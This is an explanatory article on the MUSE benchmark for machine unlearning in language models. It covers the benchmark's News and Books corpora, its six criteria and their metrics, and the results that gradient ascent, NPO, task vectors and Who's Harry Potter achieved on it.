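# MUSE: a six-way test of machine unlearning in language models

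## What MUSE tests, and the texts and models it uses

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) is a benchmark for machine unlearning, the attempt to change a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts. It supplies the texts, models that have learned them, and six criteria for judging a model after unlearning. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced it in the preprint *MUSE* that July. Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and Yangsibo Huang share first authorship, and the ten authors come from the University of Washington, Princeton, the University of Southern California, the University of Chicago and Google Research. An early version went to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, and the final paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

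### Exact and approximate unlearning

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it scraped from the web and some of it private or under copyright. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data. In the survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) cite this right and The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft among the pressures behind unlearning research. Deleting a row from a database would satisfy an erasure demand, but a model has no such row. Training on one article changes billions of numerical weights very slightly, and those weights also encode everything else the model has learned.

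In exact unlearning, the developer removes the disputed texts (the forget set) and retrains the model from scratch on the rest (the retain set). This certainly works, but for a large model it means paying for the whole training run again, possibly with every new request. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead, for example by running training in reverse on the forget set. It costs very little by comparison, but someone then has to test whether it worked.

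Training involves chance, so one dataset can yield many slightly different models. A strict definition of unlearning therefore has to compare distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give one in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. Let Q be the distribution of models that retraining on the retain set produces, and P the distribution that an unlearning procedure produces. Unlearning is exact if P = Q, and approximate if dist(P, Q) ≤ τ for a stated distance and tolerance τ. The distance may compare the models' weights or their behaviour.

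MUSE compares behaviour. Ideally, Shi and colleagues write, the unlearned model and a retrained one would get about the same score on any text, whatever the measure. Nobody can try every measure, so they asked what the people involved in a removal request would care about. Suppose an author asks a company to remove the Harry Potter books from its model. The author, as data owner, has three expectations:

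1. No verbatim memorization: the model does not reproduce passages from the books.
2. No knowledge memorization: it cannot answer questions about what the books contain.
3. No privacy leakage: nobody can tell from its behaviour that it once trained on the books.

The company, as deployer, has three of its own:

4. Utility preservation: the model stays as good as before at everything else.
5. Scalability: the method still works when the request covers far more text.
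6. Sustainability: it still works when further requests follow, one after another.

Shi and colleagues explain the privacy criterion with the example of a medical model. If an outsider can work out that a patient's record was in the training data, they can link that patient to a disease, even if the model no longer repeats any of the record. Shi and colleagues also concede that their list of criteria is incomplete. A data owner might want a formal guarantee, or proof that nobody can recover the text from the model's internal activations, and a deployer might prefer a method that does not require keeping the retain set.

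### The News and Books corpora

News consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023. Shi and colleagues divided them at random into a forget set, a retain set and a hold-out set. None of the models trains on the hold-out set, so it shows how a model behaves on unfamiliar text. In Books, the forget set is text from the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is pages from the Harry Potter FanWiki, an encyclopedia written by fans. News is the cleaner experiment because its forget and retain articles differ only by chance. Books is closer to a real request, since a publisher may want the novels removed from a model while the company behind the model still wants it to answer questions about who Harry Potter is.

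The dataset appendix gives these sizes, in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads):

| Corpus | Forget set | Retain set for scoring | Retain set for training | Hold-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.3 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Books | 1.1 million | 0.5 million | 0.2 million | 0.6 million |

The Books hold-out set is Harry Potter text too, so the forget set cannot be the complete series.

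The numbers differ in a table elsewhere in the paper, which compares MUSE with an earlier benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) presented in *TOFU*. The table lists 0.8 million tokens for the News forget set and 3.3 million for the Books forget set. According to the body of the paper, however, both figures belong to News. The basic forget set has 0.8 million tokens, and Shi and colleagues collected more articles to extend it to 3.3 million for the scalability test. The larger figure seems to have been entered in the Books row by mistake. This matters a little because the same table describes a corpus 22 times the size of TOFU's 0.15 million tokens. That ratio is correct for the extended News set, but for Books it is about seven.

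MUSE provides a second retain set because many unlearning methods keep training on retained text while they work on the forget set, to stop the model from degrading. Measuring utility on the same text would give those methods an unfair advantage. They train instead on the second set, which the target model has also learned but which MUSE does not use for scoring.

MUSE uses questions to test knowledge, as opposed to wording. Shi and colleagues cut each corpus into excerpts of 2,048 tokens. For each question, they drew an excerpt at random and, in a new conversation, asked the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for a question that only the excerpt could answer, plus a short answer copied from it character by character. They then discarded every pair whose answer did not appear word for word in the excerpt. For example, one News question was what share of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023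 came from the United States (69%).

This filter catches invented answers but not nonsensical ones. In one of the paper's sample pairs, the question is which spell opens things and the answer is "Portuguese". The word appears in the wiki excerpt, which explains that something is Portuguese for "open", but it is the name of a language. The paper does not report how many such pairs passed the filter. They add noise to every model's knowledge scores alike, so they distort a comparison between two models less than they distort either score alone.

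### One base model, two fine-tuned models

The experiment has to start from a model that has not been trained on the texts. For News, Shi and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, Meta's model with 7 billion parameters, which came out before the BBC articles did. The Harry Potter books are too old for a model's release date to rule them out, so for Books they used ICLM-7B, a research model from one of Shi's earlier projects, whose pretraining data does not include the novels. That data may still include quotations and plot summaries from the web, but every model in the Books experiment is built from ICLM-7B, so they all share any knowledge gained this way.

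MUSE makes two models from each base model by fine-tuning, a short round of additional training. It trains the target model on both the forget set and the retain set, and the retrained model on the retain set only. The fine-tuning settings, given in the appendix, are five passes over the data, a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32. An unlearning method receives the target model and the forget set, and can also use retained text. It should turn the target model into one that behaves like the retrained model.

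The attraction of this design is that the exact reference takes relatively little compute. For a commercial model, it would take a new pretraining run over trillions of tokens. In MUSE, the forget set came in only at the fine-tuning stage, so "training again from scratch" means fine-tuning the base model again on a few million tokens. Shi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They used only one retrained model per corpus to represent the whole distribution Q, a shortcut that is hard to avoid. Maini and colleagues point out that the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, which is infeasible with large language models.

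### The price of brief fine-tuning

A text that a model learned last, in five passes, may be much easier to remove than one it learned during pretraining. Ren and colleagues add that the model's worse answers about the forget set may have little to do with the unlearning method, because neural networks tend to lose recently learned knowledge under almost any further training, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

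There is now direct evidence of the difference, though from models that handle images as well as text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same unlearning method with the same settings on two kinds of knowledge: real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining, and invented ones added by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass, while the pretrained knowledge decayed far more slowly in both models they tried. They also offer a proof that removing pretrained knowledge must damage other knowledge, given certain assumptions about how the model stores it, whereas fine-tuned knowledge can be removed without such damage by restoring the original weights.

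The proof only partly applies to MUSE. The model learns MUSE's retain set in the same round of fine-tuning as the forget set, so restoring the base model would remove both and lower the utility score. The experimental finding is more worrying because, if it holds for plain text, MUSE makes methods look more effective than they would be on a request to unlearn pretraining data. *PreUnlearn* (2026) makes the same distinction between benchmarks, placing MUSE and TOFU in the fine-tuning group, and describes unlearning from the pretrained model as closer to real deployment.

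A controlled comparison is possible without fine-tuning, but it costs much more. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on the ordinary corpus and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and other texts inserted up to 256 times each. *Hubble* offers the models as a testbed for unlearning.

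MUSE also gives each method a complete forget set, so its scores don't measure how well a forget set can be assembled in practice. Real requests name a work, and somebody has to find it in the training data. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. The same words also turn up elsewhere, in a Python file and a restaurant review. When they assembled forget sets with a standard text search and ran an unlearning method on six models, the number of passages the models could recite fell by 21% on average for the requested works and by 23% for works nobody had asked to remove.

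### TOFU, WMDP and the meaning of "unlearning"

TOFU has the same basic plan as MUSE. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on this data, then tested unlearning methods on removing 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They too trained a reference model on the retained data alone. Because the authors are invented, the models could not have learned about them in pretraining, whereas MUSE has less assurance of this for Harry Potter. But TOFU contains only questions and answers, so it has no long passages for a model to reproduce, and it does not test successive unlearning requests.

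TOFU has one advantage in how it uses its reference model. Its forget-quality score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference respond differently to the forget set, so a model can fail by retaining too much about the invented authors or by avoiding the right answers more than the reference does.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this kind of problem, where the forget set is precisely specified and success means matching a model retrained without it. They think much of what is now called unlearning is something else. A request to "forget Stephen King" might cover the author's life, the novels, quotations from them or the film versions, and choosing among these is a policy decision that no dataset settles. They do not object to stopping a model from talking about a subject, which may be useful, but they would call it suppression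 or refusal. One of their examples is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If it were taught to refuse those problems, it would pass many unlearning tests but keep all the mathematical skill it had gained. None of MUSE's six criteria measures whether a model has kept a skill of that kind.

By this standard, they place TOFU closest to the definition but object that later papers use it without the reference model. They place WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, outside the definition because it has no defined set of training texts to delete and counts worse performance alone as success. They find that MUSE fits the definition only partly. Its privacy test compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference model, but its two memorization tests treat a lower score as better, so a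 model that produces no usable answer can score better than the reference.

Yoon and colleagues answer the obvious objection, that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check a deletion, by allowing researchers to use a proxy if they disclose it. For text that came in through fine-tuning, one proxy they accept is a retrained model from the same stage of training. MUSE has such a model and reports its scores next to all the others, so readers can make the comparison that the memorization scores leave out.

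The two definitions of success conflict in Books. The retrained model's training data includes the fan wiki, which covers much of the same material as the novels, so the model can be expected to answer some questions about them. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, a properly unlearned model should answer those questions too, but MUSE's second criterion, read literally, requires it to answer none.

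## How each of the six criteria is measured

MUSE measures each of four criteria with a single number per model, and a script can compute all four numbers in one run. The other two criteria, scalability and sustainability, are trends, so measuring them requires a series of unlearned models.

### Verbatim memorization

VerbMem, the score for word-for-word memorization, comes from a completion test. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set, lets it write on, and compares the result with the passage's real continuation. If x[:l] stands for the first l tokens of a passage x, and f(x[:l]) for what the model f writes next, then

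VerbMem = the average, over all passages x in the forget set, of ROUGE(f(x[:l]), x[l+1:])

ROUGE is a family of measures for judging automatic summaries against human ones. MUSE uses the variant ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Suppose a passage continues "the ferry left the harbour at dawn in thick fog" and the model writes "the ferry left at dawn and sank". The longest shared sequence is "the ferry left at dawn". Those five words make up 5/7 of the model's text (the precision) and 5/10 of the original (the recall). The score is the harmonic mean of the two (F1), which is 0.59 here, or 59 on MUSE's scale of 0 to 100.

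A model can score some points just by writing grammatical English. If it wrote "the minister left the meeting at noon in a hurry", it would share "the", "left", "the", "at" and "in" with the ferry sentence, in that order, and score 50 without having memorized anything. Longer texts seldom match as closely as this contrived pair, but two unrelated English passages will hardly ever score zero.

Averaging can hide a passage that the model has memorized. If a model recited one passage in a hundred perfectly and scored 20 on each of the others, its VerbMem would be 20.8, the same as that of the retrained News model, which never saw the passages. A publisher would care a great deal about the one recited passage. The released code can report the maximum instead of the mean, and anyone checking for copyright problems should probably look at both.

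### Knowledge memorization and utility

KnowMem uses the same comparison on short answers. For each question q with reference answer a, the evaluator records the model's answer f(q):

KnowMem = the average, over all question-answer pairs (q, a), of ROUGE(f(q), a)

ROUGE-L is a crude measure when answers are only a few words long. One News question is who will moderate a Twitter event with the politician Ron DeSantis, and the reference answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". The reply "David Sacks" is correct but scores 67, because it contains only two of the four reference words. "Tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" is wrong and scores 50. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a model can score well by matching parts of the answer unrelated to the fact in question. The problem disappears when the answer is a single figure, such as 69%, because a short reply is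 then either right or wrong.

MUSE measures utility with KnowMem too, using questions about the retain set, where a higher score is better. This is a narrow measure of utility because it tests only whether the model can still answer questions about the BBC articles or wiki pages it was supposed to keep. Damage only to other abilities, such as writing code or translating, would not lower the score.

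### Why zero is the wrong target

The News model retrained without the forget set scores 20.8 on VerbMem and 33.1 on KnowMem, and the Books equivalent scores 14.3 and 28.9. These scores are above zero partly because ROUGE-L counts matches on common words. Some answers can also be guessed from the question, and others probably appear in the retained articles or wiki pages.

If unlearning means behaving like the retrained model, a News model should score about 20.8 and 33.1 on the two memorization measures. But MUSE treats lower as better, so a model that answers every prompt with a row of commas gets a perfect 0 on both. That failure is easy to detect because the model's utility score is also 0. A model that breaks down only when the forget set comes up is harder to detect because its utility score can look normal. The only sign is that its memorization scores are lower than those of the retrained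 model, which never saw the text.

Shi, Lee and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the scores by redrawing the test items at random 9,999 times and recomputing the averages. For the retrained News model, the 95% interval runs from 18.5 to 23.7 for VerbMem and from 26.8 to 39.5 for KnowMem. A KnowMem score of 38 is therefore hard to tell apart from the reference score of 33.1. The intervals account for the choice of passages and questions but not for randomness in training.

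### Privacy leakage: the membership test

The usual check for the third criterion is membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training a model on a text raises the probabilities it assigns to the text's words, so a text whose words get unusually high probabilities was likely in the training data.

MUSE uses a version of this test called Min-K% Prob, which comes from an earlier paper with several of the same authors. In that paper, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the observation that most words in any text are easy to predict and reveal little. An unfamiliar text tends to contain a few words that take the model by surprise, such as an odd name or an unexpected verb, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The test therefore ignores the easy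 words:

1. For each token, compute the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after the preceding tokens.
2. Keep only the k% of tokens with the lowest values.
3. Average those values. A higher average means a more familiar text.

For example, a model might give the five tokens of a text the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02. With k = 40, only the last two count, and the average of their natural logarithms is −2.56. If training on the text raises these two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, and the others stay above them, the average rises to −0.80.

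Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested this method on five models, using Wikipedia articles from before and after the models were trained, and found that it beat the simpler method of averaging over all tokens. They also used it to audit a model that other researchers had made to unlearn the Harry Potter books, and found that the model could still produce related copyrighted content. When Shi, Ajith and colleagues tuned k, 20 worked best out of five values from 10 to 50, but the MUSE code uses 40 by default.

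Min-K% Prob gives every text a score, but turning that score into a yes-or-no guess requires a threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the need for one. It is the probability that a random text from the group labelled "members" has a higher score than a random text from the other group. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than a coin toss, and 1 means they separate the groups perfectly. A value of 0 also means perfect separation, but with the group labelled "members" scoring lower.

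In the MUSE paper, the forget texts are the members and the hold-out texts are the non-members. The documentation of the released code reverses these labels, which can easily mislead anyone who reimplements the test. In practice, MUSE's AUC is the probability that a random hold-out text looks more like training data than a random forget text. The News target model has memorized its forget texts, so this almost never happens, and its AUC is 0.00.

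A result this clear depends on the five passes of fine-tuning. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that attacks meant to detect pretraining data barely beat random guessing in most settings. They attribute this partly to the huge datasets and few passes used in pretraining. On a model trained that way, the AUC might be close to 0.5 even before unlearning, in which case the test couldn't show whether unlearning had worked.

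### From AUC to PrivLeak

PrivLeak is the relative difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the retrained model's:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

Shi, Lee and colleagues give the retrained News model an AUC of 0.47 and accept a PrivLeak between −5% and +5%. This produces the following scale:

| AUC of the unlearned model | PrivLeak | Meaning |
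|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −100% | Forget texts always look more familiar than hold-out texts |
| 0.447 | −5% | Lower limit of the accepted band |
| 0.47 | 0% | Same as the retrained model |
| 0.494 | +5% | Upper limit of the accepted band |
| 0.50 | +6% | The test is no better than a coin toss |
| 0.967 | +106% | Forget texts nearly always look less familiar than hold-out texts |

In the fifth row, the membership test fails completely, which is what the data owner wants, but the model still falls just outside the accepted band because the retrained model's AUC is slightly below 0.5. A chart legend in the paper gives that AUC as 0.48 instead of 0.47, and with 0.48 the same model would pass at +4%. A result this close to the limit should not count as a failure in practice.

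Large PrivLeak values of either sign reveal membership. A strongly negative value means under-unlearning, where the forget texts are still more probable than comparable texts the model has never seen. A strongly positive value means over-unlearning, where the method has made them less probable than those unseen texts. In the example of the medical model, someone who finds that a patient's record is far less probable than other records of the same kind can conclude that the hospital had it removed, and therefore that the model once trained on it. AUCs of 0.97 and 0.03 are equally useful for inferring membership.

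The reversed labels change the size of the PrivLeak score as well as its sign, so two teams that use different labels can't convert their results just by changing the sign. With the paper's labels, every AUC becomes one minus its value in the code. The retrained model would have an AUC of 0.53 and the target model 1.00, so the target's PrivLeak would be +89% instead of −100%.

PrivLeak also summarizes the whole forget set in one number, so opposite errors can cancel out. If a method left half the forget texts more familiar to the model than every hold-out text and the other half less familiar than all of them, the AUC would be exactly 0.5, even though an outsider could identify every forget text. The 2023 paper on Min-K% Prob also reported how many training texts the test identifies when it wrongly flags no more than 5% of other texts. That figure reveals more about the risk to individual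 records, but MUSE doesn't include it.

### The baseline, and who can compute it

The formula includes the retrained model because the forget and hold-out texts may differ for reasons unrelated to training. In News, a random split keeps the two sets alike, so the retrained model's AUC is close to 0.5. Suppose the hold-out articles were all a year newer and full of unfamiliar names. A model trained on neither set would still predict the older articles better, and the retrained model's AUC might be 0.3. Comparing against 0.5 would then make a perfectly unlearned model appear to retain the forget set. Subtracting the retrained model's AUC removes this error.

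However, dividing by that value changes the scale. At a baseline of 0.5, the accepted band allows the AUC to move by 0.025 in either direction, but at 0.3 it allows only 0.015. PrivLeak percentages from different corpora are therefore not directly comparable. The starting points also differ. Before unlearning, the target model has a PrivLeak of −99.8% on News but only −57.5% on Books.

PrivLeak is best understood as a research measure for comparing methods, because computing it requires a retrained model, which a company that receives a real removal request normally doesn't have. The company can compute its own model's AUC if it has suitable hold-out texts, but it has no retrained model's AUC to compare it with. Assuming a baseline of 0.5 instead would be reasonable only if the hold-out texts were effectively a random sample from the same source as the forget set. For a novelist's collected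 works, the company would need writing by the same author that the model has never seen.

### Scalability and sustainability

The fifth and sixth criteria have no formulas or pass marks. The evaluator repeats the unlearning under increasingly hard conditions and plots how a score changes.

To test scalability, Shi, Lee and colleagues applied each method to News forget sets of about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 million tokens and measured the utility of each resulting model. A scalable method would keep utility constant as the forget set grows.

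To measure sustainability, MUSE splits the full 3.3 million tokens into four separate parts of about 0.8 million each. A method unlearns the first part from the target model, then the second part from the resulting model, and so on, so damage can build up across rounds. MUSE measures utility after each step.

A deployer may not be able to avoid this by collecting requests and handling them together. The paper gives an example based on European data protection rules. Alice asks a company to delete her data, and 31 days later Bob asks it to delete his. If the company has to fulfil each request within 30 days, it must finish unlearning Alice's data before it hears from Bob, so his request applies to the updated model.

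The method has processed the same 3.3 million tokens after the largest single request as after four successive requests, so comparing the two results gives a rough idea of how much worse the method does when it unlearns in stages.

In both experiments, the published curves show only utility, which mainly matters to the deployer, although the paper's definition lets an evaluator track any score the data owner values. The curves don't show whether a method removes 3.3 million tokens as thoroughly as 0.8 million, or whether Alice's articles are still gone after the company has handled Bob's request. An evaluator could check the second point with the released tools by running VerbMem on the first part after the fourth request.

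### Running the evaluation

The evaluation script from Shi, Lee and colleagues writes a table with one row for each unlearned model it is given. The columns are VerbMem on the forget set, KnowMem on the forget set, KnowMem on the retain set, and PrivLeak. By default, the model generates up to 128 tokens for VerbMem and 32 for KnowMem, always choosing the most probable next token. The script then averages the ROUGE-L scores. PrivLeak uses Min-K% Prob with k = 40.

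Users can change all of these settings, for example by replacing Min-40% with Min-20%, Min-60% or perplexity (how predictable a text is over all its tokens). Such changes can be a useful check, since a method that passes only at k = 40 has not hidden much, but the results can't be compared with the published ones. Methods that act only during text generation leave no altered model to save, so users call the evaluation function directly from their own code.

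The script's output has no columns for scalability or sustainability. To test them, a user has to produce an unlearned model for each forget-set size and each successive request, then run the script on each model. Entries on the public MUSE leaderboard consist of the script's output file, so they cover only four of the six criteria.

According to its repository, MUSE is now officially maintained in OpenUnlearning, a software package that Dorna and colleagues built to run MUSE, TOFU and WMDP in one framework. The package also lets users apply measures from one benchmark to another, such as PrivLeak on TOFU.

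MUSE does not score everything a deployer may want from unlearning. Shi, Lee and colleagues concede several gaps, including formal guarantees, and point out that a deployer may want the model to remain good at learning from further fine-tuning or from examples in a prompt. Deployers may also want unlearning to be computationally efficient, but the running times listed in the paper's appendix do not count towards any criterion. The study did not examine whether unlearning harms the model more for some groups of users than for others, a concern the paper raises particularly for underrepresented groups.

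## What the original experiment found for eight unlearning methods

In July 2024, Shi, Lee and colleagues ran MUSE on eight unlearning methods built from four ideas then in common use. None of the eight met all the criteria. The scores in this section, and the inconsistencies between the paper's text and tables, come from the second version of the preprint, dated 14 July 2024. This section cites the 2025 conference version only where its abstract repeats a claim.

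### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, a long series of small weight changes that each make the training text a little more probable. Gradient ascent (GA) takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction. It needs only the forget set, and it minimizes

L(GA) = the average, over all texts x in the forget set, of log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text.

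The trouble with GA is that it pushes gently on the words the model knows best and hardest on words it has already lost. The strength of the push on a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.01 when the model is almost certain of the token (p = 0.99) and 0.99 once p has fallen to 0.01. The loss has no lower limit, so nothing in it stops the process.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's usefulness drops to zero and it starts writing gibberish. In an earlier experiment, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used GA to stop the language model GPT-2 Large from writing toxic text. This eliminated the toxic text but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text from 16.4 to more than 10 billion.

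GA also penalizes words that have little to do with the forget set. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of Harry introducing himself with "My name is". Lowering the probability of "Harry" there changes what the model knows about the phrase "my name is", which it should keep, more than what it knows about the novels.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. They adapted it from direct preference optimization, a way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as a pile of rejected ones. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the target model, then

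L(NPO) = (2/β) × the average, over the forget set, of log(1 + r^β)

The gradient of this loss is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight for each text:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1 and W = 1, so NPO's first step is the same as GA's. As a text becomes less probable, r and the weight W both shrink. Shi, Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes W 0.67 for a text that has become a thousand times less probable and 0.18 for one that has become ten billion times less probable. A passage of 2,048 tokens becomes ten billion times less probable if each token loses only about 1.1% of its probability, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

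Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, GA moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The model therefore collapses much more slowly with NPO, but it can still collapse. On TOFU, NPO combined with training on retained data was the only method they tried that made the model convincingly forget 10% of the data while keeping it useful, so NPO was the strongest candidate going into MUSE.

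### Task vectors and Who's Harry Potter

The other two methods first train the model further on the forget set, the text it is supposed to forget. The resulting reinforced model shows how that text changes the model, and each method then applies the opposite change.

With task vectors, the subtraction happens in the weights:

unlearned weights = target weights − (reinforced weights − target weights)

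Ilharco and colleagues had good results with this idea when they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. But their starting model had not yet been fine-tuned on the toxic comments, so their vector captured all of that training. In MUSE, the target model has already learned the forget set, and the vector captures only the change from ten more passes. If the model has little left to learn from the text, the vector may reflect little of how the model first learned it.

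Who's Harry Potter (WHP) applies the subtraction to the model's predictions. To estimate what a model that hadn't been trained on the novels would write next, Eldan and Russinovich compared the original model with a reinforced one and lowered the scores of words that the reinforced model scored higher. This sometimes has the opposite effect. If the original model ranks "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, and the reinforced model swaps them, the formula can make "Ron" even more likely.

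Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second source of predictions. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions from the books with neutral replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They then made these replacements in the text and recorded how the model continued it. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to give these neutral continuations after the original wording. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining.

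MUSE tests a much simpler version with no dictionary and no final fine-tuning. It changes the probabilities each time the model picks a word:

p(unlearned) = p(target) − α × (p(reinforced) − p(target))

Suppose the target model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.6 and the reinforced model gives it 0.7. With α = 4, the new value is 0.2. A word that is less probable under the reinforced model, say 0.03 instead of 0.05, rises to 0.13. The target model's weights don't change, and the deployer has to run two models to produce each word. MUSE's WHP scores therefore don't show how well the full method works.

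### Two regularizers and the training settings

GA and NPO use only the forget set. To protect the rest of the model, MUSE also combines them with two regularizers, extra loss terms computed on retained text:

- Gradient descent on the retain set (GDR) trains the model in the normal way on retained text while GA or NPO works on the forget set. It rewards the model for predicting the words that really come next.
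- KL divergence minimization on the retain set (KLR) penalizes the model when its probabilities for retained text drift away from those of the target model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KLR rewards the model for predicting what it predicted before, right or wrong.

Six of the eight methods are GA and NPO, each used alone, with GDR, or with KLR. The other two are task vectors and WHP. The regularizers slow training. On the machine Shi, Lee and colleagues used, one training step took 4.1 seconds with GA alone and 9.1 seconds with NPO plus KLR.

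The researchers ran GA, NPO and the four combinations with the AdamW optimizer for up to ten passes over the data, using the same learning rate (10⁻⁵) and batch size (32) as the original fine-tuning. The scores depend heavily on when unlearning stops, so they checked utility after each pass and stopped the first time it fell below the retrained model's. If that never happened, they used the model from the tenth pass. They chose α, the strength of WHP and of the task vectors, by the same comparison.

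A stopping rule that checks the model only once per pass can miss a collapse that happens within a few steps. In Zhang and colleagues' smallest TOFU test, GA reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. In MUSE, GA and plain NPO both stopped after the first pass, when their utility was already zero. Checking every few steps might have found a better model before that point.

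### The scores

The table gives the two reference models and five of the eight methods.

| Corpus | Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Target | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News | GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2 | 0.0 |
| News | NPO + GDR | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8 | 40.5 |
| News | NPO + KLR | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
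| News | Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| News | WHP | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6 | 28.3 |
| Books | Target | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books | Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books | GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Books | NPO + GDR | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| Books | NPO + KLR | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Books | Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Books | WHP | 18.0 | 55.7 | +56.5 | 63.6 |

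On News, GA has perfect memorization scores and a PrivLeak close to zero, but its utility is 0.0, which means the model can no longer answer questions about anything. Its PrivLeak is probably good only because the model's probabilities have become meaningless and can't be used to detect membership. A membership test that guesses at random gives a PrivLeak of about +6% on News. Plain NPO also scores zero on both memorization measures and on utility, with a PrivLeak of +24.4.

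NPO with GDR removes the wording of the News articles, but the model can still answer many questions about them. Its VerbMem of 1.2 is far below the retrained model's 20.8, while its KnowMem of 54.6 is much closer to the target model's. One plausible reason is that the unlearning acts on long passages of news prose, whereas the KnowMem test consists of short questions. The PrivLeak of +105.8 is extreme over-unlearning, and an outsider could pick out the forget articles almost without error. Checking only for copied passages would miss both the remaining knowledge and the privacy leak.

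NPO with KLR is more conservative on News. It keeps 83% of the retrained model's utility and cuts VerbMem by more than half, though not quite to the retrained model's level. But its PrivLeak of −95.8 means the membership test works almost as well as it did before unlearning (an AUC of 0.02, against 0.00 for the target model). KLR keeps the model's predictions on BBC articles close to the target's, and the forget set also consists of BBC articles, so KLR may preserve some of what NPO is meant to remove.

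On Books, WHP cuts VerbMem from 99.8 to 18.0 while utility falls by only three points. KnowMem hardly changes, and PrivLeak is well above zero. This is arguably the best result in the experiment for a publisher that cares only about copied passages, but it doesn't meet the needs of one that also wants the plots removed.

NPO with GDR scored clearly below the retrained News model on VerbMem (bootstrap intervals of 0.3 to 2.3 and 18.5 to 23.7) and above it on KnowMem (47.5 to 61.5 and 26.8 to 39.5). It is less clear whether NPO with GDR lowered KnowMem at all, because its interval overlaps the target model's (58.7 to 69.0).

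Other gaps are too small to rank methods by. On News, GA with KLR is indistinguishable from NPO with KLR, scoring 27.4 on VerbMem, 50.2 on KnowMem and 44.8 on utility. NPO with KLR loses ten points of utility, but its interval (39.8 to 51.1) still slightly overlaps the target's (50.7 to 59.9). Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Comparing the models question by question would have been more sensitive, since they all answered the same questions.

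The printed interval for NPO with KLR's KnowMem score on News looks like a mistake. It runs from 41.8 to 61.5 around a score of 49.0, which is oddly lopsided, and 61.5 is also the upper limit in the row above. PrivLeak scores have no intervals, but a gap as wide as the one between −95.8 and +105.8 is clear without them.

### Larger and repeated requests

Shi, Lee and colleagues tested scalability and sustainability only for GA, NPO and their regularized variants. Utility fell as the News forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and it tended to fall markedly with each of four successive unlearning requests. The paper plots these results but gives no table of values.

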